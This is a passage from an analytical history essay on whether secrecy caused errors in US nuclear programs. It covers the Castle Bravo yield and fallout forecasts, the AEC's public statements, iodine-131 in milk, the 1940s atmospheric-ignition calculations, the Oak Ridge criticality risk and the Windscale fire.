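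After the Castle tests began, Los Alamos reexamined the lithium-7 figure. By July 1954 one of its scientists had arrived at a value within about 8 percent of today's and more than six times the one accepted four months earlier. An experiment confirmed the new value later that year. Anyone who knew that the old figure had been far too low and that the yield had been far higher than predicted could easily have concluded that the first explained the second.

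### The 2024 rebuttal

Bates and Chadwick, both of Los Alamos, report that the laboratory's modern computer programs do not support that conclusion. In their calculations, lithium-7 reactions "did not contribute very significantly" to Bravo's yield. They agree that the designers treated these reactions very crudely, but an error in one input makes the final answer wrong only if the answer depends heavily on that input.

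The result contradicted an account that Bates and Chadwick's own laboratory had long accepted, so they asked Livermore for an independent check. Peter Rambo ran Livermore's programs on the same problem and obtained similar results. Bates and Chadwick can only speculate about the real cause, but they suspect other deficiencies in the pre-test calculations. Little documentation survives on how scientists at the time resolved the discrepancy, and they concede that the true reason "may never be fully understood".

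This is good evidence against the usual explanation. The authors had access to the relevant programs and records, they were correcting their own institution, and a second laboratory with its own programs agreed. But the second laboratory's check was not completely independent, because both laboratories may rely on some of the same nuclear data.

The published paper also does not state how many megatons the lithium-7 contributed, or whether the modern programs reproduce the measured 15 megatons. For the calculations, it cites an internal Los Alamos report from March 2024 by number, without a link. That report is probably not public, because its number begins with LA-CP, while the reports that Los Alamos clears for unlimited release begin with LA-UR. Outside physicists can check the history of the lithium measurements against old journals, but they have to take the central result on trust.

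If the rebuttal is right, Bravo may not be an example of an omitted process. The designers might have used a wrong number elsewhere, represented a known process badly, or left out something that nobody has yet identified.

### Would outside reviewers have caught the error?

If the usual explanation is correct, there is only weak evidence that people outside the program knew something its designers did not. Bates and Chadwick argue that by 1954 physicists knew enough about how lithium-7 breaks up to have expected the reaction, citing a 1952 review in an ordinary physics journal. An attentive outsider could therefore have warned that lithium-7 might not be inert.

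Estimating the size of the effect would have been much harder. The first published measurement came from Los Alamos, appeared on the day of the test, and was far too low. An outsider who relied on it might well have agreed with the designers that lithium-7 would add little. But Los Alamos reached its accurate July figure mostly by analyzing measurements that already existed. A capable physicist with access to those measurements and a reason to study them might have reached the same figure before the test, and insiders had at least as much opportunity to do so as anyone else.

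Secrecy did prevent outsiders from applying what they knew, because a reader of the 1952 review could not tell that the forecast for a weapons test depended on it. The program wanted to hide even the yields of its tests from foreign governments. Kunkle and Ristvet explain that this was the main purpose of the large exclusion zone around the Pacific test site, and that task force ships and aircraft had authority to destroy intruders who did not respond.

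The program did release some of its basic physics. In 1947, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory included the wartime lithium measurements, labeled "Los Alamos unpublished", in a public compilation. Outsiders can correct individual numbers when such data are published, but they can't correct the secret calculation that uses them.

A physicist's warning that the yield might be double the forecast also probably would not have changed the decision. The people responsible for safety had already asked how large the explosion could be, received an answer of about 15 megatons, and gone ahead. A better estimate might have saved some equipment, but it probably would not have kept fallout off the inhabited islands. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached those islands even at the expected yield.

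If Bates and Chadwick are right, these questions cannot be answered, because nobody can establish whether outsiders had the missing knowledge without knowing what it was. An open program might have caught the error quickly, or the error might have depended on physics that no one understood in 1954. Bravo is therefore poor evidence that secrecy caused the error, although it is a clear example of a secret program making a badly wrong forecast.

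The case against secrecy is stronger for the seventy years after the test. According to Bates and Chadwick, the lithium-7 explanation appears in internal Los Alamos documents as well as in popular histories, one of which quotes Harold Agnew, a physicist who took part in the Castle tests and later directed the laboratory. So people with security clearances, who had far better access than any historian, accepted an explanation that their laboratory now rejects. Part of the reason is that the scientists of the 1950s were busy and wrote little down, which can happen in any fast-moving field. But outsiders could not repeat the calculation, so the correction had to wait until someone inside the laboratory chose to check it.

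## Did outside scientists judge fallout better than the Atomic Energy Commission?

Separately from the error about Bravo's yield, the task force that ran the test wrongly forecast that the inhabited atolls would be safe from fallout. Within five hours, potentially lethal amounts were landing on the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. Outside scientists had too little information to make a better forecast before the test. They did much better afterward, once radioactive ash had reached Japan and American officials no longer controlled all the evidence. But only some of the AEC's false reassurances were honest mistakes, because in others it hid things it already knew.

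### What the planners assumed

The forecast relied heavily on the Mike test of 1952. The task force had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship before that explosion. Later surveys accounted for only about 5 percent of the radioactive debris. Many planners concluded that the rest had risen into the stratosphere, the calm upper air that begins at about 60,000 feet in the tropics, and would stay there until it was harmless. *Castle Bravo at 60* (Wellerstein, 2014) gives a simpler explanation, that the wind carried most of Mike's fallout north over open sea and the surveys mapped only the small part that went south.

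Some insiders saw the gap in fallout monitoring before the Castle tests. In December 1953, scientists in Project Sunshine, a study of how radioactive strontium spreads around the world, concluded that nobody had made a measurement that could detect debris from the Mike test if it had fallen. Thomas Shipman, who led the health division at Los Alamos, wrote that year that in high-yield tests "some material obviously is coming down somewhere" and that it might land on inhabited islands. By then, planners had decided to avoid evacuations during Castle if they could, partly to save money.

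Merril Eisenbud, who directed the AEC's Health and Safety Laboratory, later recalled that an influential group insisted the Mike test had produced no fallout. He said the military refused to provide a standby evacuation force because it expected no fallout from the Castle tests either (quoted in Pierce, 2024, *It's The 70th Anniversary Of The Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*). Kunkle and Ristvet dispute several of Eisenbud's recollections. They attribute the refusal to the Navy-led Pacific command. The task force had warned that command of a "remote possibility" of fallout on populated atolls.

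The planners allowed for the possibility that the stratosphere would not trap everything. They rejected a weather officer's proposal to relax the wind requirements, and they widened their safety margins, for example by counting fallout for 12 hours instead of 6 and including smaller particles than before. But their model treated the source of the fallout as a column 15 miles wide that reached only to the base of the stratosphere. Debris above that height would take more than 12 hours to fall at the usual rate, and they thought it would no longer be dangerous by then.

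At the midnight briefing before the test, forecasters specifically considered Rongelap. As a worst case, they assumed a light wind toward it at 10,000 feet. According to *The Bravo Accident*, they calculated that debris would take 12 to 15 hours to arrive and would decay to safe levels on the way. The Nuclear Museum writes that the commanders went ahead despite an increased risk to nearby islands. The commanders knew the winds were not ideal, but records cited by Kunkle and Ristvet show that they believed the islands would be safe. They were wrong, but there is no good evidence that they expected to harm anyone.

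The winds at Bravo were almost as forecast, but the forecast left out fallout from the head of the cloud. Ten minutes after the explosion, the head was 75 miles across and still growing, and it contained pulverized coral in grains large enough to fall quickly from the stratosphere. The true source of the fallout was about 100 miles wide. Wider margins on the lower column could not make up for omitting the head, so the error in predicting Bravo's fallout is a clearer example of an omitted process than the error in predicting its yield.

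Even the most alarming secret forecast underestimated the fallout. In November 1953, Lieutenant Colonel Norair Lulejian of the Air Force estimated that a 10-megaton explosion at ground level could spread lethal radioactivity 30 to 50 miles downwind. Only 45 copies of his report existed, and Eisenbud, who was responsible for monitoring beyond the test area, was not on the distribution list. But the task force had the report and used Lulejian's method in its own forecasts.

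### The people in the fallout

The explosion took place at 6:45 a.m. on 1 March. The table gives Kunkle and Ristvet's figures for the people the task force evacuated. Doses are in roentgens, a measure of exposure to gamma rays. About 100 roentgens can cause radiation sickness, and several hundred can kill. The task force's normal limit for its own personnel was 3.9 roentgens.

| Group | People | Miles from the explosion | Estimated external dose (roentgens) | Hours until evacuation was complete |
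|---|---|---|---|---|
| US servicemen on Rongerik | 28 | 155 | 78 | 34 |
| Residents of Rongelap | 64 | 125 | 130 | 53 |
| Fishing party on Ailinginae | 18 | 90 | 80 | 59 |
| Residents of Utrik | 154 | 315 | 17 | 78 |

The first warning came on the afternoon of the test, when a radiation monitor on Rongerik went off its scale. The weathermen there had not been trained to interpret its readings. Commanders doubted the report because a tracking aircraft had found nothing. They believed it had passed near the atoll, but it had changed its route. That evening they ordered two aircraft to survey the islands, but the orders sat in a ship's radio room for about 12 hours. These were ordinary failures of communication, and greater openness might not have prevented them. But silence did leave the Marshallese without instructions. Jabwe, the health practitioner on Rongelap, closed the wells and cisterns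 on his own initiative.

Commanders also left about 400 people on Ailuk, although they expected them to receive a lifetime dose of nearly 20 roentgens, well above the commanders' own limit, and two ships were available to move them. The commanders accepted this risk on behalf of the islanders, who had no say. Kunkle and Ristvet consider the decision open to criticism, though they note that the landing at Utrik had shown how dangerous an evacuation through surf could be.

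The Rongelap evacuees suffered hair loss, skin burns and changes in their blood. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout may account for up to 55 percent of the cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and Ailinginae, according to an article held by the National Security Archive at George Washington University. The community returned home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because the atoll was still contaminated.

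The *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 crew members, was about 85 miles from the explosion, outside the exclusion zone set up to protect the test's secrets. Before each test, the task force's aircraft searched for ships in a separate radiation zone, a wedge extending 500 miles downwind, but they missed the *Lucky Dragon*. Its crew probably received between 100 and 500 roentgens, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors attributed his death to radiation, while some American doctors attributed it to his treatment, which included dozens of transfusions. The dispute continues.

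### How much of the harm came from the higher yield?

Kunkle and Ristvet blame the forecast rather than the yield, and their best evidence is Union, the 6.9-megaton Castle test. Its cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes, three times the width the planners had assumed for Bravo.

If the dose had risen in proportion to the yield, a 6-megaton Bravo would have given the people of Rongelap about 52 roentgens instead of 130. This calculation is crude, and a smaller cloud might have reduced the dose further. But even 52 roentgens is 13 times the task force's limit. The islanders were in danger because of the fallout forecast, though the extra yield may explain more than half of their dose.

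### Three secret maps

After the test, three groups with access to the secret data drew maps of the fallout. Few instruments had been on the open ocean, so each group had to assume how radioactivity was distributed in the cloud. The Air Force's research command assumed that 80 percent was in the stem and drew a band 170 miles long and 35 miles wide, with the inhabited islands near the middle. The Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory assumed that about 90 percent was in the head and drew a much wider pattern, with the islands at its edge. RAND's map fell between the two. All three maps matched the readings from the islands reasonably well.

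The program then found a way to test these assumptions. After Yankee, a similar explosion in May, scientists sampled seawater across a large area and produced a map that best matched the Navy's. Measurements from aircraft flown through clouds from tests in 1956 showed that the head was five to ten times as radioactive as the stem. This was good science, done in secret by competing groups willing to measure what they had guessed.

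The public benefited less from it. The Air Force's map became the best-known picture of Bravo's fallout and was still in the government's standard handbook on nuclear weapons in 1977. The handbook did warn that choosing a pattern was largely guesswork. Wellerstein notes that the rival maps show fallout extending 50 to 100 miles farther.

### What the AEC told the public

The AEC first planned to conceal the evacuation, saying nothing about it unless it had to. Alvin Graves, the scientific director of the tests, objected from the Pacific that he did not want to appear "furtive" about people in American care. On 11 March the AEC issued a brief statement saying that the evacuees were well and had no burns. This may have been nearly true at the time, because the burns took two to four weeks to appear, but 18 of the people from Rongelap had arrived with itching and burning skin.

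Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told reporters on 31 March that the wind had shifted. He may have believed it, since AEC advisers had just heard that the heavy fallout lay in a strip only 20 miles wide, consistent with a small cloud blown off course. On 9 April, however, the task force told AEC headquarters that the winds had been close to the forecast, which gave officials there good reason to know that the explanation was wrong. It persisted, and even Wellerstein repeated it in 2014.

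Strauss also said that radioactivity in the ocean would become undetectable within 500 miles of the test site. A Japanese research ship, the *Shunkotsu Maru*, found contaminated water and fish that summer, and in 1955 the AEC's own survey detected low levels across much of the western Pacific. Strauss seems to have been mistaken rather than dishonest. Wellerstein attributes the AEC's wider response partly to honest ignorance and partly to a wish to appear in control.

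### Ash, Rotblat and Lapp

The *Lucky Dragon* brought fallout ash to scientists whom the AEC could not silence. Kenjiro Kimura's group at the University of Tokyo identified many of the radioactive elements in the ash, and Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist in Osaka, measured contamination on the boat and its catch. American officials would not tell Japanese doctors what the ash contained because its composition could reveal something about the bomb. Japanese chemists worked out much of the composition anyway, so the secrecy hindered the doctors more than it protected the information.

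Nishiwaki shared his data with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had left the Manhattan Project before the bomb was finished. Rotblat inferred that most of Bravo's energy had come from fission, the process that creates most of the radioactive material in fallout, and published his reasoning in 1955. He was right, since Wellerstein attributes 10 of the 15 megatons to fission. People who had assumed that a hydrogen bomb would be relatively clean had therefore badly underestimated the hazard.

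The American physicist Ralph Lapp worked from public reports about the boat and the islands. In November 1954 he warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that fallout from one large bomb could endanger people over thousands of square miles. On 15 February 1955 the AEC said publicly that Bravo had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that survival there might have depended on shelter or prompt evacuation.

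The AEC knew at least as much about fallout as Lapp did, but he was free to publish. The secret maps dated from 1954, and the National Security Archive has published a model from that year that superimposed Bravo's fallout on the northeastern United States. For most of a year, the government had understood the scale of the danger and kept it from the public. Meanwhile, civil defense officials were planning to evacuate cities into the countryside, where fallout could have reached people without shelter.

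In the same statement, the AEC reassured Americans about domestic testing, saying that all nuclear tests to date had exposed the average resident to about a tenth of a roentgen, roughly as much as a chest X-ray. That figure described radiation from outside the body and left out most of the danger from contaminated food.

### Iodine in milk

Fission produces large amounts of iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine. Cows take it in from a wide area of pasture and pass it into their milk. When a child drinks the milk, the iodine collects in the thyroid, a small gland in the neck, so a modest amount on the ground can give the gland a large dose. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate from the Utrik evidence that thyroid doses from swallowed fallout averaged about 50 times the external dose. Half of the iodine decays every eight days, so investigators who arrive months later find almost none.

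The AEC had judged the safety of its Nevada tests mainly by external radiation, and nobody had regularly measured iodine in local milk during the heaviest fallout of the early 1950s. Around 1962, Harold Knapp, a scientist in the AEC's fallout studies branch, found a way to estimate what they had missed. He used later tests to relate the radiation on the ground to the iodine in milk, then applied that relation to the old ground readings. He concluded that infants in St. George, Utah, who drank local milk after a test in 1953 could have received thyroid doses of more than 100 rads. (A rad measures the energy that tissue absorbs, and for gamma rays it is close to a roentgen.)

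Gordon Dunning, an AEC safety official who had long defended the Nevada program, opposed publishing Knapp's report. An internal panel reviewed it before the AEC released it in 1963, and *Nature* published a version the next year. The AEC had originally misjudged fallout by leaving out the main route by which it reached children. The later resistance to Knapp's report was an attempt to keep a correct finding quiet, but it only delayed publication.

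Outside scientists had much of the evidence before Knapp did. Lester Van Middlesworth, a physiologist at the University of Tennessee, reported iodine-131 from fallout in cattle thyroids in 1954. British authorities discarded milk contaminated with iodine-131 after the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, and the Caltech geneticist Edward Lewis published estimates of infants' thyroid doses from fallout in 1959. Most of the Nevada fallout had already landed by then, but Van Middlesworth's finding came early enough to have led the AEC to test milk during the 1955 and 1957 test series. This is the best evidence that wider review could have reduced the harm. But his paper was public, so AEC scientists could have acted on it themselves, and their failure to do so was due more to unwillingness to investigate than to a lack of information.

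The National Cancer Institute's 1997 study supported Knapp's main point. It estimated that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests had given about 160 million Americans an average thyroid dose of roughly 2 rads, with doses several times higher for young children. Some of the most exposed counties were in Idaho and Montana, hundreds of miles from the test site. The institute's estimate of the resulting thyroid cancers ranged from about 11,000 to 212,000, because the effect of such doses is very uncertain. Although the institute was a civilian health agency with no weapons secrets to protect, it too was slow to publish. Congress had asked for the study in 1983, and much of the work was complete years before it appeared.

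### An outside estimate that was too high

Some independent critics were wrong. In 1969 Ernest Sternglass, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, argued that fallout had killed about 400,000 American infants. Infant mortality had fallen steadily until about 1950 and more slowly afterward, and he attributed the slowdown to nuclear testing. But a decline in mortality can slow for many reasons, and he had no good way to rule out the others.

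The strongest rebuttal came from Arthur Tamplin, a scientist at the AEC's Livermore laboratory. He calculated that fallout might have caused about 4,000 deaths, a hundredth of Sternglass's figure. AEC officials liked his criticism of Sternglass but disliked his estimate. They urged him to leave the estimate for a specialist journal, but he published it together with the criticism.

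## How did a secret project rule out setting the atmosphere on fire?

Twelve years before Bravo, a few physicists in the wartime bomb project asked whether an atomic explosion could start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone. They worked in secret, and no outsider reviewed their answer before the first test, but it was right. This is the main case of closed review succeeding on a risk of human extinction.

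### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley, California, to study bomb design with Oppenheimer. One of them, Edward Teller, hoped to use the heat of an atomic bomb to fuse the nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He then asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Fusing nitrogen nuclei releases energy, so the first reactions might heat the air around them enough to cause more. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

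Another member of the group, Hans Bethe, was a leading authority on fusion in stars and later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In a 1991 interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled checking whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. He found it "just incredibly unlikely", and he thought Teller was soon convinced. Meanwhile, Oppenheimer had taken a train to consult his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton, at Compton's lakeside vacation home in Michigan. They agreed that the question needed more work.

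At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, and the two apparently wrote an unpublished report on it in 1943. By the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, Bethe had no doubts left. He told Horgan that his only fear that morning was that a component he had helped design would fail. The physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the air would catch fire.

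Their confidence rested on theory. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that before Trinity nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In October 1945, Teller told Fermi that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the earlier conclusions relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a motive to make its risk look small by comparison.

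The reassurance also did not reach some senior people. According to Bethe, Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and went on worrying. James Conant, one of the project's top administrators, saw the Trinity flash last longer than he expected and briefly thought that the atmosphere had ignited.

### The 1946 report

The fullest early account of the argument is LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946. Because it dates from a year after the Trinity test, it is only indirect evidence of what anyone had worked out beforehand.

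A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The main loss is radiation from electrons moving through the hot air. Air is transparent to most of this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next region. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that the losses exceed the gains at any temperature.

The project's physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were uncertain. Nobody knew how often colliding nitrogen nuclei would react, so they assumed a rate close to the highest they thought possible. They also assumed that every reaction released as much energy as the most energetic one, and left out several effects that would probably have made ignition harder.

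They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor", and they found it disquieting that this ratio shrinks as the air gets hotter, falling to about 1.6 above 100 billion degrees. But they wrote that heating enough air to that temperature would take bombs greatly exceeding any then under consideration. Even with such bombs, they argued, the electrons would lose additional energy to light passing through the hot air, and this would stop the reaction. Wiescher and Langanke quote the warning about larger bombs as a sign that the danger remained, but their quotation ends just before this second argument.

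The report qualifies its conclusion on the last page, where it leaves open the possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way. It adds that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

Some of that work followed in the early 1950s, also in secret, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who used it, later said that for security reasons nobody had told them directly why the data mattered. They still measured the reactions successfully, and found that nitrogen was less likely to fuse than the 1946 report had assumed. Withholding the purpose did little damage here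 because the experimenters had a narrow task, but it left them poorly placed to suggest that their superiors might be worrying about the wrong reaction.

### Compton's "three in a million"

The figure of three in a million, which popular accounts often give as the project's estimate of the chance of destroying the world, was first of all a limit on acceptable risk. It comes from a 1959 article in *American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton had decided that the project should proceed only if calculations put the chance below that figure. Buck reported that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Later retellings have also garbled the number, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

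There is little reason to believe anyone calculated such a probability. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no probability in the 1946 report and nothing from which to derive one. In 2000 he asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it far too large. In the 1970s Bethe had given a different explanation, that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton.

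Kent doubts that Buck just misreported Compton. As far as he knows, Compton never corrected her, although the article made him look willing to gamble with humanity's survival. Compton probably did say something of the kind. If so, the figure is fairly good evidence of what risk one senior official thought acceptable, though poor evidence about the physics. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Compton thought the stakes of not building the bomb were very high too, since he feared that Germany would build it first.

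### Review in the open

Public argument began soon after the war, when Bethe (1946) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why neither air nor water could explode. He wrote that an atomic bomb heats its surroundings to roughly a million degrees, while the centers of ordinary stars reach about 20 million. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, yet they take millions or billions of years to burn them, and they can sustain their reactions only because radiation escapes from them very slowly. Bethe calculated that in water as hot as a star's center, fusion would fall short of replacing the lost heat by a factor of at least 10²⁶.

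Bethe's article was more confident than the secret report that his colleagues finished five months later. He described the existing bombs as "safe by enormous margins", though he also called for a new analysis before any test of an improved bomb. Outside physicists could check his reasoning against published theory, but not against the report's more pessimistic calculation or its closing doubts, because the report stayed classified until 1973. (Wiescher and Langanke give 1979, but a government letter from 1975 already lists it as declassified.) Before the first hydrogen bomb test, Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported a complaint from Bethe and the physicist Frederick Seitz that secrecy made it almost impossible for the full facts to become known.

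In November 1975, H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist in Chicago, reopened the question in the *Bulletin* with an article called "The Ultimate Catastrophe". He cited Buck's interview with Compton and asked for new calculations on modern computers. Bethe replied that there was "no chance whatever" of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere, and that people had enough good reasons to oppose nuclear war without adding a false one.

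Dudley was wrong about the danger and, according to weapons scientists, confused about much of the physics. But his article led the government to ask the Livermore laboratory for a new study. Batzel (1975), Livermore's director, reported the results in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. His staff assumed a nitrogen reaction rate several times higher than the 1946 report had, and an energy source far more powerful than any weapon. The simulated burning stopped almost at once, after adding less than 2.5 percent to the energy of the source. They also tested a chain of reactions that the physicist J. R. McNally considered more dangerous than the one in the 1946 report, and it did not spread either.

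The first detailed calculation that any physicist could read and challenge appeared in a physics journal in 1979, long after the largest nuclear tests. In it, two Livermore scientists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, found that the oceans could burn only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium as they do, and then only with an explosion of 20 million megatons.

Wiescher and Langanke's reassessment supports the old conclusion. They note that the largest nuclear explosion in history, a 50-megaton Soviet test in 1961, did not reach the conditions needed for ignition. They also identify a reaction that the 1946 report did not consider, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Nuclear tests had roughly doubled the atmosphere's share of carbon-14 by the 1960s. This had no bearing on ignition, but it was a global effect on the nitrogen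 that the report was about. Wiescher told Advanced Science News that the early testers did not know how reliable their models were, and that in hindsight the models "were pretty good".

### The comparison with Bravo

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, is less willing to call the episode a success. He credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously, but notes that they had no external review and that their country badly wanted the bomb, which left them open to motivated thinking. He also notes that American weapons scientists later made a serious error in the Bravo calculation, even though they had spent longer on it and knew more about fusion by then. Ord argues that before anyone risks the world on a calculation, the chance of a major mistake in it should be below 1 percent, and doubts that the wartime group could have met that standard.

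Ord attributes Bravo's excess yield to lithium-7, an explanation Los Alamos scientists have since rejected. His argument does not depend on it, since the forecast was badly wrong whatever the cause. A more important difficulty is that the two conclusions could tolerate very different amounts of error. The Bravo forecast failed because of a mistake of a factor of two or three. A mistake of that size would also exceed the 1946 report's narrowest margin, 1.6, but that margin applies to air about 100,000 times hotter than Bethe's estimate for the surroundings of a bomb. At temperatures a bomb could produce, the physicists could have been wrong by many powers of ten and still reached the right conclusion.

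Ord's comparison is a stronger objection if the calculation left out a process. Bravo's fallout planners also added generous margins, which did not help because the planners had left out most of the cloud. Exaggerating every known reaction does not protect against an unknown one, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted that they might have missed a way for the air to burn. The best reply is Bethe's comparison with the stars, which would reveal a dangerous reaction even if no physicist had thought of it. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because scientists' knowledge of temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

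The wartime physicists were therefore probably right to be confident, because even large mistakes on this problem would have been harmless, not because closed review had made their work reliable in general.

### Why closed review worked

Several other conditions helped. The checkers had one clear question to answer, whether a reaction in the air could sustain itself. The Berkeley group was small, and its members could argue in person without compartmentalization. It also included some of the world's best-qualified people. Few outsiders, if any, knew more about fusion than Bethe.

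They were also applying theories developed in the open. George Gamow had worked out how nuclei overcome their electrical repulsion, and in 1938 he and Teller had published a method for calculating reaction rates in stars. Physicists in several countries had tested and discussed these ideas before the war. A program working on an entirely new subject could not borrow theories that had already held up under open review.

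Teller raised the danger himself, and Oppenheimer reported it to his superior. The physicists wanted the bomb to work, but they also had an unusually strong reason to be careful, because a mistake about the atmosphere would have killed them and their families along with everyone else. The officials who left about 400 people on Ailuk in 1954, by contrast, were accepting a risk to other people.

Still, Teller, who had raised the danger, also helped write the report dismissing it while he was campaigning for much larger bombs, which was an obvious weakness in the process. Ord suggests that the project could have set up opposing and independent teams, and secrecy would not have prevented this.

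### Who had no say

Nobody consulted the people whose lives were at stake. Ord writes that a single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, arguably had no right to decide for humanity whether the checking had been thorough enough. An accurate estimate would not answer that objection, because someone still had to choose how much risk was acceptable, and expertise in nuclear physics gives no special authority to make that choice. If Buck's account is right, Compton set that limit himself.

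Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, raised a related concern in March 1946, before a planned underwater test. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. He feared that the public might turn against science if scientists seemed careless about such a danger. His letter reached General Groves, but it is unclear whether it changed anything.

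German scientists had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had not given him a final answer on whether a chain reaction would stay under control. Neither side could check the other's work. Ord points out that if Teller's fear had been correct, a German bomb could have caused the same disaster as an American one. Canceling the American project would not have removed the danger, and warning Germany would have revealed that the project existed.

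## When did withheld knowledge cause accidents?

The physicists who ruled out igniting the atmosphere could discuss the whole problem with each other, but people elsewhere in the nuclear programs often could not. In some cases, a specialist in one office understood a danger that the people handling the material had never heard of.

### Oak Ridge, 1944

At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Manhattan Project separated uranium-235, which readily sustains a chain reaction, from the much more common uranium-238. Senior staff there knew what they were separating but not how the bomb would work, and most workers knew neither. If too much purified uranium-235 collects in one place, a chain reaction can start by accident. In a factory, the main danger is a burst of radiation that can kill anyone nearby.

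Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* how the Los Alamos physicists discovered that the Oak Ridge plant was unprepared for the danger of handling purified uranium in water. Oak Ridge staff kept making mistakes when they measured the uranium-235 in their samples, although Los Alamos had sent written instructions. The physicist Emilio Segrè asked to visit. The Army objected, because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place, but he insisted. At the plant he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, unaware that it might be dangerous.

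The Army had considered the risk. Its officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required, and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much at once. But they did not know that water slows neutrons, or that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily, both of which were elementary knowledge at Los Alamos. Because of these effects, a small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb could start a chain reaction in a water solution.

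Oppenheimer told Segrè to survey the whole plant at Oak Ridge while two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities. Feynman, who led one of the groups, then took the results to Oak Ridge. He found that Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall.

The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules reliably without understanding them. He added, as Oppenheimer had instructed him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes and allowed Feynman to explain it.

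Feynman recommended adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and spacing the boxes farther apart. Oak Ridge staff set up groups to make their own calculations and redesigned the new plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium accumulate. When Feynman returned a few months later, he could not read the blueprints, so he pointed at a symbol at random and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a flaw, which they could recognize themselves because they now knew what to look for.

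Feynman told these stories from memory, years later, to amuse people. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26 year old physicist may have saved Oak Ridge*, on a local tourism site, dates his visit to 1944 and places it at the Y-12 plant. The secrecy he describes fits the Army's regulations, which forbade teams to discuss each other's work. His claim that the plant "would have blown up" is harder to accept as it stands. By his own account, Oak Ridge had produced only tiny amounts of uranium-235 when Segrè visited, so the danger came mostly from what the staff planned to do next.

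Richard Feynman saw need-to-know rules slow work at Los Alamos. The Army had assigned young technicians to run calculating machines without telling them what the calculations were for, and the group solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work, they solved nine in three months. Some of that improvement came from running several problems through the machines at once, but Feynman credits the technicians with inventing better methods as soon as they understood the purpose.

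### Windscale, 1957

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from the American nuclear program its scientists had helped to build. Britain therefore designed its own reactors, called piles, to make plutonium for weapons, and built two at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England. Each pile had a core of graphite blocks, and its fuel was cooled by air that then left through a chimney about 400 feet high.

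Neutrons knock the carbon atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that the graphite can later release suddenly as heat. Engineers call the stored energy Wigner energy, after Eugene Wigner, a physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project's reactors. To prevent an uncontrolled release, the Windscale operators periodically warmed the pile to release the energy under supervision.

By October 1957 the operators knew that graphite stored energy, since they had already released it at least seven times. But they did not understand the process well. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the designers had built the pile before they knew it would need such releases, and it had too few instruments for them. David Mosey, a nuclear safety specialist quoted by the magazine, found that the only formal written guidance was a memo of less than a hundred words.

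On 8 October the operators heated the pile a second time while parts of it were still warming from the first heating. This most likely caused at least one metal fuel casing to fail and the exposed uranium to start burning. *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) describes how the operators misread the rising temperatures two days later and turned on fans to cool the core, which fed the fire. They tried carbon dioxide and then water, and the flames died down only after they shut off the fans.

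How much American secrecy contributed to the fire is uncertain. The effect is named after Wigner, which indicates that the Americans understood the basic phenomenon, and an early warning from them might have led the British to install better instruments. But by 1957 the British had several years of experience with their own piles. The fire probably started because they misjudged how soon and how fast to reheat this particular pile, and American advice might not have prevented that mistake.

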